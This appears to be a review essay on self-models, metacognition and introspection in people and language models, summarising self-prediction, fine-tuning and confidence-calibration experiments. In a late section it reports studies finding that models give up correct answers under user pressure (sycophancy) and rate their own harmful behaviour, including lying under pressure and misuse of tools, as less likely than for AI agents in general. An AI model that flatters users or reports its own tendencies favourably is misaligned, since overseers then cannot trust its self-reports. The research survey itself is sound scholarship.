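# Experiments that test whether people and AI systems model their own decisions

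## What a self-model is and what a test of one needs

A self-model is a representation that a person, or perhaps a machine, has of what it knows, how it makes decisions and how it is likely to behave. Psychologists have long looked for self-models in people, and researchers have recently run similar tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Suppose a woman finds out by accident that her friends are planning a surprise party for her, and at the party she has to act as though she hadn't heard. It helps to know that her friends don't know that she knows, but Mazor et al. (2026) point out in *Pretending Not to Know* that this isn't enough. She also has to work out where she would have looked first, what she would have said and how long she would have taken to recover. For that she needs a self-model, some picture of how she behaves when surprised.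 Knowing about the party makes it harder to use, because people who know how something turned out tend to misjudge what they would have believed otherwise, even when experimenters ask them to correct for it.

### Four terms that come apart

Mazor (2025) gives the most careful definition of a self-model, in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*. His example is a shopper looking for a durian, a strong-smelling fruit. She smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none. Her conclusion depends on her belief that she would have smelled a durian if one were there, so she sniffs a mandarin. Smelling it gives her no information about the shop's stock, but it shows her that her nose is working, which makes her surer that there are no durians.

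On Mazor's account, a self-model is generative, meaning that a person can use it to predict her own reactions in situations she has never met. She couldn't do this with only a list of remembered facts about herself. The model is also simplified, and she often can't put it into words. Self-simulation means using such a model to work out what one would do in a given situation. The guest of honour at a surprise party simulates herself, but she would be relying on memory if she just repeated what she did at her last one.

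Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control it. *The future of metacognition research* takes an example from the psychologist John Flavell, who described children studying material until they said they were ready for a recall test. The older children usually were ready, but the younger ones usually weren't. The children were monitoring their learning when they judged whether they were ready, and controlling it when they decided to stop studying. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, include both monitoring and control in their definition, while Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, mention only monitoring and evaluating. Liu and colleagues also note that writers on language models often use the word for any system that reviews and revises its own output.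 This use is loose, because a model can review someone else's text in the same way.

Introspection means learning about one's own states in a way that is not available to an outsider with the same public evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), someone learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror. This is not introspection, because anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way.

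A person can easily have one of these without another. A man who has missed a lot of trains knows that he underestimates how long packing takes him. He has a self-model of sorts, but he didn't get it by introspection, and his wife knows the same thing from the same evidence. Someone who notices that she is hungry is introspecting, but she needs hardly any self-model to do it. A pupil who marks her own practice test with the answer key and then rereads the chapters she failed is monitoring and controlling her learning, again using evidence that anybody could check. The guest of honour is simulating a state of ignorance that she isn't in, so she can't introspect on it.

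### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a stretch of text, its context, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. On the way to those logits it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers. Researchers call these numbers activations or hidden states, and they are the nearest thing a model has to a private inner life. A formula then converts the logits into probabilities:

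*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and *T* is the sampling temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1. The token with the higher logit has a probability of 88 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 73 per cent at 1 and 62 per cent at 2. A higher temperature therefore makes the text more varied and sometimes stranger. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the context, and the model then computes the next set of logits.

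A model's context holds the instructions, the question and everything the model has written so far. This includes the reasoning trace, text in which many current models work through a problem before answering. When a model draws a conclusion about itself from its own earlier text, it is using evidence that an outsider with that text could also use.

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small set of examples, that changes how the model computes. Experimenters use it to give a model a habit they know about in advance, or to train it to answer questions about itself. Even without such training, a model can talk fluently about its own certainty and doubt because it learned from human writing, which is full of people doing so, and this fluency is no evidence that the model is describing itself accurately.

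### The four parts of a test

A test of self-knowledge must specify a fact about the subject, a response that would reveal knowledge of that fact, and a way to measure the fact that doesn't depend on the subject's own report. It must also include an outside predictor, which is a person, model or program that tries to infer the same fact from public information.

In an invented example, Ada will take a quiz of 100 questions on capital cities, and the fact to be known is which questions she will get right. The day before, she reads each question and responds "I'll get it" or "I won't". Marking the quiz supplies the truth. She gets 70 questions right, and her forecasts match the results on 84 of the 100 questions.

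Ada scored higher than the 70 she would have got by forecasting a correct answer every time. Her friend Ben, who has read the questions and seen her answers to an earlier quiz, then forecasts which questions she will get right and scores 82. He has noticed that she knows Europe well and Central Asia badly. The region is a surface cue, a feature of the question that lets a forecaster succeed without consulting Ada's state of mind, and Ada may have relied on it too. Her two-question lead over Ben could also be luck. If Ben had scored 72, Ada's larger lead would need explaining, though a sceptic would first want to know whether Ben was any good at forecasting.

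That last worry also applies to real experiments, where researchers give the observer in Ben's role different resources. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, consider an observer who sees only a model's input and output texts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, use simple classifiers that see only the input. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require the model to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with no more computation. This standard is hard to apply because nobody can try every such process, but it guards against comparing the model with a weak observer.

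Instead of making a statement, Ada could bet on each question or skip the ones she is unsure about. Mazor et al. chose pretence partly because it may reveal self-knowledge that people cannot report. The truth is harder to measure when the fact is an internal state or the reason for a choice, because there is no quiz to mark. Experimenters then often set the state or reason themselves.

Sampling temperature is a convenient fact of this kind. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had a model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the sampling temperature was high or low. They treated a correct judgement as a valid, if modest, case of introspection. Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and varied whether the prompt asked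 for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature.

Song and colleagues then gave other models the prompt and the finished sentence and asked for the same judgement. The model that had written the sentence was no more accurate than the others, and none of them did better than guessing. These were mid-2025 models, and the result concerns one setting that a model has no obvious reason to track. Still, it is a clear case in which a judgement based on a surface cue could be mistaken for self-knowledge.

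### Privileged access and second-order representation

To beat a well-equipped Ben, Ada would need privileged access, meaning information about herself that nobody could recover from the questions or her observed behaviour. Aoki and colleagues use hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a physiological measurement. For a language model, they require that an observer with only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity in question, and that the model can because its internal states encode it.

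Philosophers often mean more by "privileged access". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides it into an especially secure kind of knowledge and a method that only the person herself can use. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) uses "privileged" only for the security and calls the exclusive method "peculiar" access. The experiments mostly test for the method. A subject could have a private way of learning about its own states and still be wrong fairly often, as Song and colleagues explicitly allow.

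Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order representation as well as privileged access. A representation is second-order when it is about another of the system's own representations. For example, if a system answers "Canberra" to a question about Australia, "that answer was a guess" is about the answer rather than about Australia. Singh and colleagues compare this to reflection in programming, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values themselves. Every language model uses its hidden states, but it is an open question whether any model also represents them.

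Much of the disagreement over whether language models introspect comes from how many of these requirements a writer adopts. Comsa and Shanahan adopt neither. Their "lightweight" definition requires only that a model accurately describe an internal state and that the state help cause the description. Song and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the reading when she wakes, and she correctly says that she has a fever. Her temperature caused her report, but hardly anyone would call it introspection, so Song and colleagues also require privileged access.

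Lindsey (2026) goes further in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requiring that a model's description of its own state be accurate and change if the state changes. The second requirement rules out a model that correctly calls itself a transformer only because its training included that fact. The model must also have registered the fact about itself internally before or while reporting it, so putting an impulse to say "love" straight into words would not count. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as reasoning over the model's own policy, roughly its tendencies to respond one way or another. Its benchmark is meant to exclude both inference from the outside and self-simulation written out as text.

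Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define introspection broadly so that the definition isn't tailored to human minds. They count any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control what it is doing. This includes a person who applies everyday psychology to herself, but not a scientist who studies her own brain scan, because with present technology she couldn't use the result to control her behaviour at the time. Researchers with different definitions could agree on the results of an experiment and still disagree about whether the model introspected.

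### How a mind might know itself

Philosophers have several accounts of self-knowledge, which lead to different expectations about Ada and Ben. Some of these accounts may be compatible, since a person could know about an itch in one way and about her motives in another.

On the inner-sense account, which goes back to John Locke, the mind perceives its own states much as it perceives the world. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that a monitor does this. If a woman wants her father to fly to Hong Kong on Sunday, the monitor copies the content of that desire, puts "I desire that" in front of it and stores the result among her beliefs. If people have such a monitor, Ada should beat Ben. A fault in the monitor could also leave a person unaware of her desires without changing them. Sydney Shoemaker thought that absurd, because he held that a rational creature could not be blind to its own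 mind. Alvin Goldman objected that Nichols and Stich don't explain how the monitor distinguishes a belief from a desire, or a strong belief from a weak one. Judgements of confidence depend on that difference in strength.

David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory replaces the perception in the inner-sense account with a thought. It is primarily a theory of consciousness and secondarily one of self-knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, a mental state is conscious under the theory when it causes, without conscious inference, the thought that one is in that state. This higher-order thought is usually unconscious, and introspection occurs when it becomes conscious. An experimenter can look for thoughts about thoughts without deciding whether they produce consciousness.

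Other philosophers hold that people know themselves largely as they know others, by inference from behaviour. For example, a woman notices that she keeps driving across town for Thai food and concludes that she likes it. Peter Carruthers argues that a single system interprets both other people's minds and one's own, with inner speech and imagery as extra evidence in one's own case. If this is right, Ben should do as well as Ada if he has all of her evidence. Studies in which people sincerely misreport what drove their choices fit this account, at least for the causes of decisions.

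Gareth Evans observed that when you ask someone whether she believes there will be a third world war, she thinks about world politics rather than about herself. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule for inferring "I believe that *p*" from *p*. Anyone who follows the rule forms a true belief about herself, because people believe the premises they reason from. One objection is that thinking about *p* may create a belief that the person didn't have before the question. Another is that the rule works badly for beliefs held with less than full confidence.

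A language model could also follow Byrne's rule. If asked whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it could answer the question about Australia in the ordinary way and put "I believe" in front of the answer, without any second-order representation. Singh and colleagues regard this, like self-interpretation, as an easier standard to meet. They doubt the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states.

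## Predicting one's own answers

A researcher can test a self-model by asking a subject what she will do before she decides, then comparing her prediction with what she does. Psychologists have done this with people for decades. They usually also ask subjects to predict what other people will do, so that they can compare the two kinds of prediction.

### People forecasting themselves and their peers

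People typically think they are more likely than their peers to do something generous. They can't all be right. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, noted that people might be too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves, so they compared people's predictions about themselves and their peers with what people actually did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the figures for three situations, including the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other.

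| Situation | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

For the election, a second student read a few facts about the first, such as how much the election interested her, and forecast what she would do. In all three situations, people's forecasts about somebody else were more accurate than their forecasts about themselves. Two further studies by Epley and Dunning suggested part of the reason. People readily used information about how often others behave generously to forecast a peer's behavior, but were unwilling to use it to forecast their own.

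Forecasts can be too optimistic on average and still be informative, if the people who say they will vote do so more often than the people who say they won't. The correlation between forecasts and actions measures this, and is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they line up perfectly. In one of the voting studies that Dunning describes, it was 0.51 for people forecasting their own behaviour and 0.48 for peers who had five pieces of information about them, so the voters' inside knowledge of themselves gave them little advantage.

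Dunning also describes an experiment in which students read about a research assistant who spills a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at about 90 per cent, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected other people's rate of helping to fall from 72 per cent when alone to 50 per cent in a group. When the experimenters staged the spill, the actual rate fell from 50 to 23 per cent. The students predicted the group's effect on other people fairly well, but didn't expect it to affect their own behaviour.

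All of these acts let people think well of themselves, so the results may not carry over to more ordinary choices. Dunning also grants that people know their own doubts and anxieties, which others can't see, better than their peers do.

### The hypothetical question

An experimenter can't make a person forget a forecast she has given, but can easily get the same effect with a language model by starting a new conversation, which contains nothing from the old one.

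*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can predict its own responses. The experimenter quotes a prompt to the model, such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and asks what the second character of its response would be. In a fresh conversation, she gives the model the prompt alone. If it continues with "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". She repeats this with many prompts and compares the model's score with what it would have got by always guessing the most common answer.

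The experimenter asks for the second character of the model's hypothetical response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the question. She also forbids a reasoning trace, since the model could write out an answer such as "Fuji" there and read off the letter.

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) used an earlier, multiple-choice version of the test in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. They gave models the opening of a Wikipedia passage or an everyday conversation and asked which of five continuations they would produce. One option was the model's own continuation, three came from other models and one came from the original text. For a passage about a quilt from 1856, the options included "famous quilts include" and "notable figures whose". Chen and colleagues used the term "hypothetical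 consistency" for a model's success at choosing its own continuation.

Guessing would score 20 per cent, and the three smaller GPT-3 models did no better. The largest, davinci-003, scored 26 to 31 per cent on Wikipedia and 30 to 37 per cent on conversations. GPT-4 reached 59.9 per cent on conversations when each option was six words long. These models are now very old. GPT-4's score is also hard to interpret because the other models in that comparison were much weaker, so GPT-4 may have identified its own continuation partly by its quality.

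### Fine-tuning a model to predict itself

As well as asking about the second character, Binder and colleagues asked whether the next number in a sequence would be even, whether the model would pick one of two named options in an exam question, and whether its advice would favour making money. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 hypothetical questions about its own behaviour, paired with the correct answers, and tested it on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

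This improvement alone is weak evidence of introspection, since the model may have learned patterns that another model could learn from the same examples. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, on its own behaviour, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models then predicted Llama's answers to new prompts. Llama was right 48.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 31.8 per cent, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4 per cent accuracy and Llama predicted them with 36.6 per cent.

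The advantage appeared in both directions, so a difference in the models' general ability can't explain it. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2 per cent. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

The fine-tuned models could also predict, to some extent, how likely they were to give their second and third choices. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. A perfect forecast would give "a" a 70 per cent probability of being the second character. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about these percentages. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in its forecast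 probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had fine-tuned to predict its own answers and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. This also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts, but the new training included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where its old and new behaviour differed, GPT-4o's forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept describing its old behaviour.

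The models succeeded only when the answers they had to predict were short. They could not beat the simple baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy. It correctly predicted whether it would drop its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for the GPT-4o trained on Llama. The training also did not clearly improve performance on more distant tests of self-knowledge, such as a model coordinating with a copy of itself.

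Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. In the Mount Fuji example, earlier layers would work out "Fuji" and later layers would extract the "u", all before the model writes anything. A film review is far too long to simulate this way, which would explain the failures. Singh and colleagues accept that this process would give privileged access, but point out that it doesn't need second-order representation, because the model would be running its ordinary computation and using the result without representing that computation as its own.

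### Does a model just resemble itself?

Suppose Ben is Ada's identical twin and went to the same school. He might predict her quiz answers very well by asking himself what he would say. Ada can use the same method, and it works even better for her because nobody is more similar to Ada than Ada herself. She would then predict her answers better than a stranger could because of this similarity, and she might have no special insight into her own mind.

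In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that the outside models in Binder and colleagues' experiments were very different from the models they were predicting. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some were nearly identical versions of the same model, differing only in the random numbers from which training began.

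Their first experiment was about grammar. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probability *P* that the model assigns to each sentence:

Δ_direct = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

The first measure, Δ_direct, is positive when the model is more likely to produce the first sentence of a pair than the second. The second measure, Δ_meta, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, or whether each one is acceptable, and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model has access to its own knowledge of grammar, its Δ_meta should correlate with its Δ_direct across pairs.

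Song, Mahowald and Hu correlated model A's stated preferences with model B's direct ones for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. They also measured how similar A and B were. Introspection would show up as a stronger correlation than their similarity predicts when A and B are the same model.

They found no such extra agreement. The models' stated preferences matched those of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but a model matched nearly identical models about as well as it matched itself. After accounting for similarity, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. Some of its texts were random strings of words, on which the models couldn't agree simply because they all knew the right answer.

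This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues. Song, Mahowald and Hu did no fine-tuning, and models without fine-tuning had also done badly on Binder's questions. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25 even within one model, so any advantage a model had in predicting itself would be hard to detect. Song, Mahowald and Hu also say that larger, closed models might give a different result.

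Still, Binder's experiments don't rule out the objection. Even the result of the experiment with changed behaviour is consistent with it, because a retrained GPT-4o resembles its present self more than its former one. A better test would be to fine-tune a model nearly identical to Llama on Llama's behaviour and see whether it predicts Llama as well as Llama predicts itself.

Lindsey takes a middle position in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think these results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. On this reading, models have this access through the resemblance that Song, Mahowald and Hu describe, and the disagreement is partly about whether to call it introspection.

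### What an outsider could do for the same price

Song and Lederman's rule is that introspection must do better than any outside method that takes the same amount of computation. Under this rule, the models that guessed their sampling temperature from the style of a sentence were not introspecting. Three of the four models in Song and colleagues' experiment even reported a high temperature more often when the sentence was about a made-up creature. Song and colleagues would count it as introspection if a model could read its temperature from its internal configuration, where an outsider would need a lot of computation to find it.

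Taken literally, the rule is very hard for an experiment with hypothetical questions to satisfy. An outsider with access to Llama can give it the real prompt and read the second character of its answer, which takes about as much computation as asking for a forecast and carries no risk of error. Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks have no practical use for this reason. Yet Song and colleagues cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models, so presumably they don't mean the outsider to run the model itself. If the outsider may run it, self-prediction can pass only when the real answer takes a lot of computation to produce, for instance because the model reasons at length first.

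### Predicting a word and a verdict

*Me, Myself, and π* (March 2026) includes a task in which models predict their own answers. Its benchmark has 796 items in four tasks, and the models receive no special training for it.

In the first task, a model reads a creative-writing question and predicts the *k*-th word of the answer it would give. Scores ranged from 38.2 per cent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The design allows *k* to go up to 10, but the appendix lists tests for only the first three words. A model can predict the first word just by starting to answer, a shortcut that Binder and colleagues took care to block.

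The second task concerns ethical dilemmas with two options. The researchers generated 750 of them and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. A model reasons through each dilemma ten times, and its average probabilities for the two options are the truth to be predicted. Separately, and without reasoning, it predicts what it would conclude after reasoning. It also gives a snap judgement on the dilemma itself. The researchers then measured how far the prediction and the snap judgement each lay from the reasoned verdict, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

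*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p* is the reasoned verdict and *q* is the distribution compared with it. The result is 0 when the two are identical and large when something likely under *p* is very unlikely under *q*. GPT-5.2's prediction was much closer to its reasoned verdict than its snap judgement was.

Testing whether a model's forecast is closer than its snap judgement to its reasoned verdict is useful, because it rules out a model that simply reports its first reaction as its forecast. But a forecast could also be closer just because it is more cautious. Suppose a model's snap judgement gives option A 95 per cent and its reasoned verdict gives it 60 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is about 0.56 nats, measured from the verdict. If the model knew nothing about itself and forecast 50 per cent, the divergence would be only 0.02.

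The other two tasks run in the opposite direction, from output to input. In one, a model sees a text it wrote and picks which of several paraphrases of a question prompted it. In the other, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word. Nearly all the models scored above 90 per cent on the clue task, so it hardly distinguishes between them.

Across the benchmark, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if there were really no advantage). This is moderately strong evidence for some kind of advantage, which notably appeared without fine-tuning. It doesn't answer the objection from resemblance, because the comparison has no near-twins and doesn't adjust for similarity between models. The researchers also chose tasks on which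 different models give different answers. This keeps a model from succeeding through knowledge that all models share, but it also makes the other models' own answers a worse guide to those of the model they are predicting, so resemblance alone would produce a lead.

*Me, Myself, and π* also proposes a mechanism, which the researchers studied in the open model Qwen3-32B. It involves attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens and weights some more than others. At layer 60, where the prediction and the snap judgement began to diverge, the model spread its attention more evenly over the text when predicting its verdict. Imposing this more even pattern on the run that produced the snap judgement reproduced 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two answers' logits. The researchers call the effect attention diffusion and conjecture that it leads to a broader analysis of the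 dilemma, as reasoning would.

Three quarters of the difference remains unexplained. If the conjecture is right, the model predicts its verdict by considering the dilemma a little more carefully. This is close to Byrne's rule, under which people answer questions about their own beliefs by thinking about the world.

### Knowledge of oneself or of AI assistants

Two other studies from 2026 disagree on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model explains its answer, and a second model from an unrelated family uses the explanation to predict the first model's behavior. The model's own explanations improved these predictions more than explanations from models in other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from the model seeing its own reasoning trace, but it also appeared in Google's Gemma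 3 models, which don't produce one. The other explainers came from different families, so some of the advantage could again be due to their resembling the model less.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour in areas of practical importance, such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They ran nine sets of tests on six small-to-mid-size models and three frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In the sycophancy test, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure in each of many exam subjects, and asked the model to predict those rates.

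When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the models' predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. A model's answers about what "capable AI agents in general" would do, given the same questions, predicted its own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35. The frontier models were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones.

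Models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard, so only about 4 per cent of the measurable variation in those tests was specific to one model, which left little for a model to know about itself in particular. In tests of whether a model acting as an agent follows a company's policy, up to 97 per cent of the measurable variation was specific to one model, but the models still didn't show that they knew which tendencies were their own.

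This is compatible with Binder and colleagues' finding that their models had no advantage in predicting sycophancy either. A model may be able to simulate one word of its output but not the course of an argument with a user.

The results also resemble Epley and Dunning's. On harmful behaviours, the rates that models gave for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. Like the students in the daffodil study, the models predicted others' behaviour fairly well but their own too favourably. The causes may differ, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves.

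Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of that behaviour, but the improvement didn't transfer broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour, so a fine-tuned model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before fine-tuning.

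## Judging whether one's answer is right

In the confidence-rating paradigm, a subject says how sure she is after answering each question in a test, usually by giving the probability that her answer is right. The experimenter knows the correct answers, so she can easily compare the ratings with the results. Deciding what good ratings look like is harder, because a subject can do perfectly by one standard and fail completely by another.

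### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose Ada answers 100 quiz questions, gets 70 right, and says she is 70 per cent confident in every answer. Her average confidence equals her accuracy, so she is perfectly calibrated. But nobody could use her ratings to tell which 30 answers are wrong.

Clara also gets 70 right. She says "90 per cent" after every right answer and "60 per cent" after every wrong one. Her average confidence is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 per cent, so she is overconfident by 11 points. But her ratings separate all her right answers from her wrong ones, so she has perfect metacognitive sensitivity, while Ada has none.

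The 11 points actually understate how badly Clara uses numbers, since she is always right when she says 90 per cent and never right when she says 60. Researchers who work on language models often use the expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence:

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) · |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers at confidence level *c*ₖ, *a*ₖ is the share of them that are right, and *N* is the total number of answers. Clara's error is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 points, and Ada's is 0. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair of imaginary models to argue that this measure can give the wrong one the better score. A listener who knows Clara can read her 90 as 100 and her 60 as 0, but no such translation would make Ada's ratings informative.

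### Measuring sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, a researcher picks a threshold, such as 80 per cent, and counts every rating at or above it as high confidence. She calculates the share of right answers that got high confidence (the hit rate) and the share of wrong answers that did (the false-alarm rate). She repeats this for every threshold and plots the hit rates against the false-alarm rates. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ada scores 0.5 and Clara scores 1. Clara would still score 1 if she lowered all her ratings by 20 points, because AUROC depends only on their order.

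Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that a simple correlation between confidence and correctness also reflects a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Someone who shyly gives every answer the lowest rating will show no correlation, however much she knows about her own mistakes.

Correlations between confidence and correctness are also misleading when two subjects differ in accuracy. If a subject is only guessing, she is right by chance, and nobody could tell her right answers from her wrong ones. As a task gets easier, right answers come with stronger evidence, so confidence follows correctness more closely even if the subject is no better at monitoring herself.

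The AUROC has this second problem too. In signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions made on noisy evidence, each question gives the subject a reading that averages +*d*′/2 if one option is right and −*d*′/2 if the other is, with a standard deviation of 1. The subject picks an option by the sign of the reading, and an ideal subject bases her confidence on its distance from zero. Although an ideal subject always makes perfect use of her evidence, she gets 69 per cent of the questions right and has an AUROC of 0.66 when *d*′ is 1, but gets 84 per cent right and has an AUROC of 0.80 when *d*′ is 2.

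Task difficulty has a large effect on some measures of metacognition in real data. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including how difficulty affected them in three datasets covering 970 people. From the hardest condition to the easiest, the AUROC rose by an average of more than two standard deviations, and a common rank correlation by almost three. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) also warns about this effect in comparisons between AI models.

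Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised a measure called meta-*d*′, which is the *d*′ that an ideal subject would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Suppose someone has a *d*′ of 2, but her ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal subject with a *d*′ of 1.4. Her meta-*d*′ is 1.4 and her ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′ is 0.7, meaning that she lost 30 per cent of the evidence when she judged her own answers. Rahnev found that this ratio hardly depends on difficulty. But even with 400 ratings per person, its reliability from one day to another was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

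Experimenters can also hold accuracy constant. *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence* describes a visual task whose difficulty adjusted to each participant, keeping everyone at about 71 per cent correct. Participants' AUROCs still ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, so people seem to differ in sensitivity for reasons other than skill at the task.

The ratio only makes sense if the subject chooses between two options. Cacioli used it for open-ended trivia questions put to language models, then withdrew it because the calculation forces the ratio close to 1 on them. The replacement measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the model's confidence is known. Cacioli also found that the automatic marking had missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers because it failed to recognise answers inside longer sentences. Before the re-marking,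 the confidence of more accurate models had seemed less informative. Afterwards, this pattern was weak on one set of questions and absent on the other.

### Where confidence comes from

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three accounts of how people form confidence in their decisions. Suppose a woman watches a cloud of moving dots and must say whether it is drifting left or right.

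On a first-order account, one internal reading of the dots determines both her choice and her confidence. If the reading points strongly to the right, she says "right" and feels sure. She needs no self-model to do this. On this account, her confidence in a choice between two options can never fall below 50 per cent, because she would have said "left" if the evidence had favoured it. Yet people who press the wrong button in a fast laboratory task often realise it immediately.

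A postdecisional account allows for a person judging that her own answer was wrong. In this account, her judgement also draws on evidence that arrives, or that she finishes processing, after she chooses. The total evidence may then favour the option she rejected.

On a second-order account, her confidence comes from a separate reading that is related to the one behind her choice but not identical to it. She judges herself much as she would judge somebody else who had watched the same dots. She considers what she saw, what the other person chose and how reliable that person usually is. Fleming and Daw write her confidence as

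*z* = *P*(*a* = *d* | *X*_conf, *a*, Σ)

where *d* is the true direction, *a* is her choice, *X*_conf is the reading available for judging confidence, and Σ describes how noisy the two readings are and how closely they are related. Her beliefs about Σ amount to a small self-model. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence was about 70 per cent even when *X*_conf favoured neither direction, because the simulated subject took into account that her choices were usually right. If she has wrong beliefs about Σ, she will be systematically over- or underconfident.

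The second-order account treats people's own choices as evidence about what they saw, so it predicts that their confidence ratings should be more sensitive to whether they were right if they choose before rating than if they rate first. The ratings should also be lower on average. Fleming and Daw found support in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Sensitivity was higher when people decided before rating. Confidence was lower, but not significantly. The simple first-order account predicts no difference, although a postdecisional account might explain the gain in sensitivity if people kept thinking about the word after deciding.

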